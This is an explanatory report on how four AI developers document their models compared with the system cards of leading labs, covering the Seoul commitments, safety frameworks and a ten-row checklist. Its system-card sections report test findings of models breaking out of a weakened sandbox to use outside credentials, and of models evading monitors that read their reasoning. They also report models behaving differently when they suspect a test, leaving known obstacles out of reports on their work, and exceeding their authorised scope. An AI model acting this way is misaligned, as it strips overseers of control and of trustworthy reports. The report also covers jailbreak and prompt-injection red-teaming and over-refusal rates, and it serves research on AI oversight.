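# How Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere Document Their AI Models

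## The Seoul commitments and the documents companies publish

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually publish some written account of each one. These accounts vary widely by company and may include a page listing what the model can do, a research paper on how engineers trained it, or a long safety report on whether it could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three leading laboratories, set the pattern for the long safety report. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere also build models, though theirs have mostly trailed the leaders'. In May 2024 all seven companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge. Whether the four should publish documents like the leaders' depends partly on what they agreed to.

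### What the companies signed in May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies on the risks of advanced AI. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government updated its official page of the same title (2024) on 7 February 2025 to add more organisations. According to MLex (2025), these were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

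The commitments are voluntary, and the text names no body to check compliance. The first five of its eight numbered paragraphs cover risk management. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below them, and say what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph VI covers internal roles and resources, and the last two cover openness to outsiders. The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, roughly those that match the most advanced ones, and it is debatable how many of the four companies' models qualify.

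Signatories made three separate promises about publishing, and these differ in force.

The firmest commitment is to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". It is the only promise in the text with both a named document and a date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. The text also says that a framework should set thresholds for intolerable risk. These may be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

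Paragraph VII is looser. Signatories will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the first six paragraphs, except where publication would increase a risk or reveal commercially sensitive details to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. It should still share what it withholds with trusted actors, such as its home government, "as appropriate". An outsider who finds nothing published about a given test therefore cannot tell whether the company withheld the result or never ran the test. Paragraph VIII adds that companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company can meet this commitment by saying that they take no part.

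Only the preamble covers reporting on the models themselves. In it, the companies affirm their commitment to eight current best practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. Another is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This item sets no deadline or format, and it does not mention safety tests or their results.

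### Four kinds of document

Four names for these documents recur in the trade, and companies use them loosely.

A model card is a short, structured description of a model, its intended uses, its limitations and its test results. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Amazon has its own variant, the AWS AI Service Card, named after Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.

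A system card is a longer safety document that a developer publishes with a model. It describes tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the developer added, and why the developer decided to release the model. OpenAI made the term familiar with its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023.

Long before AI laboratories existed, universities and corporate research departments issued technical reports without waiting for a journal's peer review. In AI, the term now means a research-style paper on how a team built a model and how well it performs. The paper may cover safety in a chapter, in a paragraph, or not at all.

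A safety framework describes a company's policy and need not discuss any particular model. It names the severe risks the company watches for, the thresholds that matter and the steps the company will take if a model reaches one. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September of that year, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI calls its equivalent a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework.

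The labels overlap, so a document's contents are a better guide to what kind of document it is than its title. Amazon subtitled the paper on its Nova 2 models "Technical Report and Model Card". In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the European Union's rules for the most capable models, the speaker described the reports that companies must submit to the EU's AI Office as "basically system cards", although the public does not receive them.

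### How little a signatory can publish

The Seoul text names the safety framework but does not use the terms "system card", "model card" or "technical report". The closest it comes to a duty to document each model is the preamble's line on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. A model card would satisfy that line, and a well-written product page probably would too.

A company could arguably meet the letter of the Seoul commitments without giving readers of its documents any way to judge the quality of its assessments. For example, it might have published a framework in February 2025 and since given every new model a web page listing its strengths, known weaknesses and prohibited uses. Once a year, it might state that it assessed its models under the framework and that none crossed a threshold, but withhold the tests, the scores and the names of any outside experts as commercially sensitive.

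The commitments can also be read more strictly. Paragraph I is about assessing risks before deploying "that model or system", paragraph II about checking whether a model has breached a threshold, and paragraph VII about public transparency on both. Together, these imply that the public should learn something about the outcome for each frontier model. This reading is reasonable and probably closer to what the two governments hoped for. But it would at most require companies to report an outcome, not the methods, scores and expert judgements that fill a system card, and the exception in paragraph VII would exempt many of those anyway.

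*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise summarized the pledge as a promise to write responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for a safety framework. The post praised this as "more real" than nearly any other commitment the companies could have made, but complained that hardly anyone checked what the existing policies said or whether the companies followed them.

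The deadline seems to have had an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR's December 2025 list also has twelve companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere but not Mistral. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists Mistral among six signatories that had not yet produced a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the twelve on METR's list make up all twenty signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also put the number in default at eight.

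Publishing a framework on time did not guarantee that it met the terms. Nine days after the deadline, Journal of Cyber Policy carried a press release from the watchdog group The Midas Project, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group had found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. Later that year, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and judged many of the commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

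METR compared the frameworks of the other three companies against nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft's framework has all nine. Amazon's has eight and lacks only conditions for halting development. Cohere's has four and lacks capability thresholds, although paragraph II is about setting thresholds. On METR's count, Cohere's framework arguably falls short of what the commitments describe.

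### The four companies and their models

Amazon and Microsoft run two of the world's largest cloud businesses and sell access to other developers' models as well as their own. This comparison covers only the models each company builds itself, so it excludes what Anthropic or OpenAI publishes about models that Amazon or Microsoft resells.

Amazon's main line of models since 2024 has been Nova, which it sells through its cloud catalogue, Bedrock. The first generation included Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier for general work, Canvas for images, Reel for video and Sonic for speech. A second generation, Nova 2, followed. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire that companies answer for a group of rich democracies, Amazon stated that it publishes service cards, technical reports and model cards for Nova and updates them with each release.

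*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon stopped developing Nova Premier, Canvas, Reel and the all-purpose Omni, while still supporting them for existing customers. Amazon moved the resources to a unit called Frontier Model Research, which was to produce a single new flagship. On 1 December 2026, that unit released Ergo with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. At the end of 2026, Amazon's documents therefore mostly covered Nova rather than Ergo, its newest model.

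Microsoft has two lines of models. Phi is a series of small models whose weights Microsoft releases. MAI comes from its Microsoft AI division, which previewed its first large text model in August 2025. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) describes Microsoft's models as closed and in some cases aimed at particular jobs such as transcription, a description that fits MAI but not Phi. Many of Microsoft's best-known AI products have run on OpenAI's models.

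The French start-up Mistral says it was founded in April 2023, and its timeline dates the first Mistral Large to February 2024. By December 2026 the line had reached Mistral Large 4, which Amazon groups with open-weights models in its comparisons. A model card for version 3.5 of Mistral Medium, the mid-sized series, existed by July 2026, according to *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026), an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents.

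Cohere, based in Toronto, sells its Command models mainly to businesses and governments. When Cohere (2025) introduced its safety framework on 11 February 2025, it listed customer support, supply-chain management and the analysis of legal agreements among its customers' uses of its models. The announcement did not tie the framework to a specific model. Mistral, by contrast, had a model card but no framework that METR could find. Companies write these two kinds of document in response to different pressures, and having one is poor evidence that a company has the other.

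"Second-tier" describes how these companies' models rank, not the companies' size. Amazon, which forecast capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, is far larger than Mistral and Cohere. Yet Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon competing in AI models but "doesn't leapfrog anyone". The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo give more detail. All are out of 100, and higher is better.

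| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Ergo (Amazon) | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench, software tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 85.3 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 39.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 21.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 71.3 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 59.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 69.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 57.8 |

Ergo narrowly leads both leaders on two of the four tests. It trails them by about 40 points or more on Terminal-Bench Science and by 15 to 20 points on FMR-Bench. Amazon kept the FMR-Bench tasks out of Ergo's training data and considers them the most objective measure it has. Ergo did better on FMR-Bench than the leaders' previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Mistral Large 4 scored just below Opus 4.8. Amazon ran all the tests in the table itself except AutomationBench-AA, whose scores come from an independent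 public leaderboard. A company has reason to choose tests that flatter its own product, so the two tests on which Ergo trails deserve more weight than the two on which it leads.

None of these four tests includes a Phi, MAI or Command model. Microsoft's label is based on Herrera's description of it as a company building for particular uses, and Cohere's on its business of selling to enterprises without competing for the top of the rankings, rather than on any measurement.

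## What the leading laboratories' system cards contain

To compare the four companies with the leaders, this report uses a fixed list of what the leaders publish, drawn mostly from three documents from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. All three companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its latest on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The newer cards update many results but cover much the same subjects.

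Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one long system card. Google publishes a safety report with the full results and a model card that summarises them, according to Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. For Argon, the model card has 14 pages and the safety report 217, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who reviews the leaders' cards as they appear. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In OpenAI's Astra card, the main section on severe risks starts on page 71. Comparing another company's model card with Google's model card alone, without the safety report, would therefore be misleading.

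### The ten-row checklist

Ten kinds of content recur in these documents. A company covers one of them if it gives a fact or a result about it. A heading with nothing specific under it does not count.

| Row | Item | What a reader should find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture and size | The kind of network, its number of parameters, the hardware and software behind it |
| 2 | Training data | Where the data came from, how the company filtered it, and when it ends |
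| 3 | Capability benchmarks | Scores on tests of reasoning, coding and other skills |
| 4 | Misuse and over-refusal rates | How often the model helps with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones |
| 5 | Red-teaming | Results of deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards |
| 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
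| 7 | Finding against thresholds | Whether the model reached a level that the company's own safety framework defines |
| 8 | The model's own conduct | Tests for deception, rule-breaking and awareness of being tested |
| 9 | Named outside testers | Which organisations outside the company examined the model |
| 10 | Safeguards and release decision | The protections, who gets access and why, published on release day |

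The list combines the contents of several laboratories' cards. OpenAI covers the model's own conduct especially thoroughly, Google gives harmful manipulation more pages than CBRN weapons, and Anthropic openly reports tests on which a new model did worse than the old one. All three are weak on the first two rows.

### How the leaders built their models

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, although their system card is 319 pages long. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones. OpenAI's Astra card covers data and training in about one page.

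Google discloses a little more about row 1. It trained Argon on TPUs, its own AI chips, using JAX and ML Pathways software. Argon's model card gives a training data cutoff of March 2026 and, in Mowshowitz's summary, "the usual variety of data sources". In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google had promised more information on training data than earlier cards contained. Even so, the *Google Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, gave Google zero on whether it discloses which data from its own products it trains on.

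Google's cards for smaller models also refer readers to earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers them to the 3.7 Flash card for data processing, hardware and software, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and further limitations. This avoids repetition, but no single card describes its model in full.

Companies that release open weights can easily score higher than the leading laboratories on row 1, because outsiders can count the parameters. Ergo's size is public, for instance, while Mythos 5's is not. A model's size doesn't indicate how safe it is, so a high score on row 1 should not offset gaps further down the list.

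### Ordinary performance and misuse

Capability benchmarks are the most familiar part of any card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a model card from May 2026, compares six models, whose scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 run from 33.6% to 84.6%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model's score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare the leaders' results and found that laboratories often test different things. Even on the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Row 3 is therefore better for tracking one company's models over time than for ranking companies.

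Row 4 needs both halves because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on misuse but be useless. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. Its rate of harmless answers to single prompts was slightly lower than that of its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic gains little commercially by publishing such a result, which makes its other figures somewhat more believable.

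Anthropic also measures how often requests are refused in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but readers cannot tell from the number of blocks alone whether the filters now let more harmful requests through.

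The red-teaming in the Astra card covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI tested jailbreaks both as a fixed set and over several turns of conversation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found a decline in resistance to jailbreaks with GPT-6.2 and adjusted what the models refuse. In Argon's model card, Google wrote only that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", without giving scores. Google's safety report devotes several more pages to jailbreaks, with separate sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm.

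### Dangerous capabilities and the companies' own thresholds

One line of a system card can summarize a lot of testing, as Anthropic's biology tests show. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, the ability to help make new ones. To test Mythos 5.2, it gave teams of experts one scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the second. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overstated how new its ideas were.

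Participants and graders estimated these time savings without a control group, so the estimates are weaker evidence than a measured difference would be. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, as it had for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its decision.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up its research. For Opus 5.5, the company had reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its development work that it could attribute to AI, and it again judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold. Days before Mowshowitz's review, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in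 ability. The estimate is close to a doubling and its range extends past one, so Anthropic's finding depends heavily on the company's own judgment, though it may still be correct.

OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical, and the GPT-6.2 card groups many of its tests by the level they help to assess, so readers can see which decision a test informed. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol also reached Critical in cybersecurity, and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at High in AI self-improvement, a level Sol did not reach.

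Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Its Argon report assesses the model against them for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The report concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several other thresholds. Such conclusions are hard to compare across companies because each company writes its own thresholds and decides what counts as crossing them.

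### How models behave, and who else checks

Anthropic tested its recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that it had deliberately weakened. A model could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out, so the test mainly measures whether it will break a rule to succeed. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

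This looks like a large improvement, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings.

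Pages 20 to 70 of OpenAI's Astra card cover conduct and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The tests include deception in coding, behaviour when a search tool is broken, and whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a trap that testers set to tempt it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

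Google has expanded its coverage quickly. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described four risk domains and an "exploratory approach" to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Eleven months later, the Argon report had a long chapter on loss of control. Mowshowitz reports that Argon was much more aware of tests than its predecessor. It could also often evade monitoring of its reasoning when motivated to, though this somewhat reduced its performance on hard tasks.

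Outside testers can partly compensate for a company's interest in its own results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and the group Frontier Design. OpenAI's Astra card has sections on evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour. Google's Argon report has sections on independent testing in each misuse domain. When Google released Gemini 3, Mowshowitz objected that it had not named its outside testers, because known testers could at least confirm the basic facts. Even a named tester may not examine the released version, however. Anthropic says the version METR examined before the release of Mythos 5.2 was stronger at AI research than the one customers received.

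### Release decisions, late cards and missing ones

In September, OpenAI published the Astra card and a shorter safety overview on the day it released the model. It had already announced that a group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first. Anthropic controls access by releasing the same model in two versions, as it did with the 5.1 generation. Fable is open to everyone, and when its filters block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead. Organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions.

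Readers can learn little from system cards about models that a company holds back. In late September, OpenAI said it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Leading laboratories have also published cards late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on individual models, so the second charge depends on a generous reading of it. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after launch, and said a detailed technical report would come later, one for each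 model family. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and warned that versions of a model adapted for particular jobs can behave very differently from the original.

Gemini 4 Carbon may be a more recent case. Google announced it on 28 October as its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). In late November, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, still had no entry for Carbon, though the index may lag or Google may have published a card elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google says Carbon builds on the same safety measures as Argon. But Carbon scored higher than Argon on a security benchmark, 71% against 68%, so Argon's tests cannot fully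 replace tests of Carbon.

Cards that arrive on time can still contain errors. OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after the card's date because the quotation had come from a different Claude model. Both companies recorded the changes in public logs.

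In April 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. Any company whose models are less capable than the leading ones could give the same reason.

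## Four answers: copied, minimal, other templates, or not required

Four explanations could account for how Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere document their models. They may have copied the leading laboratories' practice, published as little as they could, or written for regulators and cloud customers, who ask for different things. They may also have reasoned that a company owes the public less when its model adds no severe risk, an argument OpenAI relied on when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model".

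More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company. Amazon could have modelled its safety framework on Anthropic's and still answered an international questionnaire in generalities. The explanations also differ in who supports them. Mistral and Cohere executives openly argue that they owe less, and outside critics have called the companies' safety frameworks weak. Amazon and an industry body have described parts of the leaders' practice spreading. No one appears to have argued in print that the companies follow regulators' and customers' templates, so that explanation is an inference from the documents.

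### The leaders' practice spread

The best evidence for this view is how similar the frameworks are. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, both Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, the three dangers that Anthropic's policy covered. Some thresholds are also worded similarly. Anthropic set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and deploy CBRN weapons. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it meaningfully increases the ability of someone with a similar education to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon.

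The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes Amazon and Microsoft but not Mistral or Cohere. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the convergence on a "non-expert uplift" threshold as an "emerging consensus". Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum represents the companies that wrote these frameworks, but anyone can check this claim against the published texts.

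Amazon has gone further and published test results for a model. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) call their paper a "system-card-style disclosure" of how the model performed against Amazon's thresholds, and hope it will serve as a "transparent template" for safety audits at other companies. They also link the release decision to the commitments Amazon made around the Paris summit, which suggests the Seoul pledge had some effect on what Amazon published.

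The practice may not have passed directly from one competitor to another. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon thanks METR, which first proposed such policies, for feedback on drafts. A shared adviser and a shared pledge could produce similar documents even if nobody at Amazon had studied Anthropic's.

METR's method also favours finding a resemblance. Its March 2025 edition builds on an August 2024 study of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, and METR checked later frameworks for the elements found in those three. The results show how much of the leaders' structure each company adopted, but they are little evidence of whether it ran comparable tests. The view that companies copied the leaders also fits Mistral and Cohere poorly, since Mistral had no framework on METR's list and Cohere's has no capability thresholds.

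### The documents are minimal

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that graded companies on safety, reviewed the new frameworks in the week of the Paris summit. About half of the companies that had promised a framework had published one, including Microsoft and Amazon. He described the policies as "all vague and weak" and frameworks in general as "mostly toothless".

Stelling and colleagues explain in more detail why a company can have a framework that tells outsiders little. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards later, so nobody can judge those safeguards in advance. The researchers conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

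California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because those that promise less have fewer commitments to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Critics have also described what adequate evidence would look like. As a low minimum, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that a company disclose whether a model exceeds dangerous-capability thresholds that the company set beforehand. It credits Anthropic with doing this for Claude 3 and 3.5. It also recommends reporting results with and without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to answer them if someone gets past the refusals.

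The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's work grading AI companies, requires more detail. It records how testers tried to draw out a model's full ability, how human experts performed for comparison, and which measurements the company used. By this standard, a statement that a company tested a model and found no significant risk counts for very little. Stanford's CRFM looks at openness more broadly, so a poor mark from it would not by itself show that severe-risk tests are missing.

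These critics mostly wrote about frameworks, and their complaints cover the leading laboratories too. Applying their verdict to the four companies' model documents requires a further inference, and Amazon's Nova Premier paper is an obvious exception. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that written commitments may not match what a company does.

### The companies followed other templates

European rules support this view most clearly. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter applies only to the "small number" with the most advanced models. A provider outside that group can meet its European duties by recording facts about its model, without assessing weapons or cyber risks. A model card organised around those facts will look sparse next to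 a system card, though it may be complete for its purpose.

Open models may need even less. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted models under a qualifying free and open-source licence from its transparency section, unless they posed systemic risk. The condition the draft cites comes from the AI Act. Mistral and Microsoft both release open-weight models, but open weights do not always come with such a licence.

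Voluntary questionnaires also affect what companies report. The G7 questionnaire includes a question about which practices a company uses to identify and evaluate risks. Amazon answered that it combines automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and "human-centric risk assessments". This is a fair answer to a question about the organisation's methods, but it contains no scores because the question is not about a particular model.

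Customers ask for different things. Cohere writes that its customers' priorities informed its aims, which are to prevent harmful outputs in the languages its customers use, make models obey the limits customers set, and avoid needless refusals. It also aligns its security programme with SOC 2, a standard for auditing how companies protect data. These matter to a bank choosing a model, which has little reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

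This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because regulators have borrowed from the leading laboratories. METR prints passages from the European Code and SB 53 beside the companies' own policies, and both call for risk thresholds of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. A company that follows the regulators' template today may be copying the leaders indirectly. The final Code and SB 53 came after the Paris deadline, so they cannot explain the wording of frameworks published in February 2025.

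### Less is owed for models that add no severe risk

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has argued since 2023 that safety efforts should focus on how people use models. He told the start-up news site Sifted that year that Mistral's models were "middleware", "almost as a programming language", and that people can write malware in a programming language too. Critics had found that the company's first model, Mistral 7B, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which rival chatbots refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2023), Mensch compared models to the C programming language, writing that governments ban malware but do not regulate C.

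If safety depends mainly on the application, a 200-page report on the model examines the wrong thing. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch made a similar argument in September 2026. He accused some American rivals of using the safety debate to hide their own negligence, and said that companies need systems to contain AI agents. Mistral gives its business customers monitoring tools for this. The Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, in *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026), reported that Mensch had earlier dismissed extreme risks as science fiction and considered AI's influence on how people think and vote the real danger.

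Cohere makes a more careful case. It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but says that studies of them lack mature methods and often don't explain clearly how harm would occur. It argues that research on biological risk considers access to information but not the later steps in making a weapon, and does not systematically compare models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". The Frontier Model Forum also says that information alone may not be enough without laboratories and materials. Cohere's complaint about methods still seems to have some force, since Anthropic's 2026 tests with expert teams had no control group.

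Cohere also argues that risk depends on where people use a model. An employee with a work account is less likely to seek help with malware than a member of the public, and Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would pose different risks. The argument is strongest for models that run only inside customers' systems.

The principle of lighter duties for weaker models has support outside the industry. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy offered as an illustration and not a recommendation, has one set of measures for developers well behind the frontier and a stricter set for those that catch up. Even the lighter set includes inexpensive tests for hazardous capabilities, and the policy calls for openness about such tests. Under this policy, a company that claims its model adds no severe risk would need to show some evidence.

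Capability is only part of that evidence, because a weak model without safeguards could help an attacker more than a strong one that refuses, as the bomb instructions from Mistral 7B suggest. To show that a model adds no severe risk, its developer would need evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability or that people can already get the same help as easily elsewhere.

### The disputed questions

Six questions of fact and judgment divide the four views.

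- **Do shared headings mean shared tests?** Two documents can both have a section on biological weapons even if one reports multiple-choice scores and the other a trial with expert teams. If the leaders' practice really spread, the methods should match as well as the headings. This matters most for Amazon, which has published the most explicit threshold tests of the four.

- **Can a technical report replace a system card?** Microsoft's case turns on this. A long account of training and benchmarks could cover the first three rows of the ten-row checklist very well and still leave out dangerous capabilities and the finding against thresholds.

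- **Do open weights make up for thin text?** Anyone can test a downloadable model, so Mistral's users can discover things that a closed laboratory's readers must take on trust. But outsiders usually start after release, when the company can no longer recall the copies, and someone with the right expertise has to do the work.

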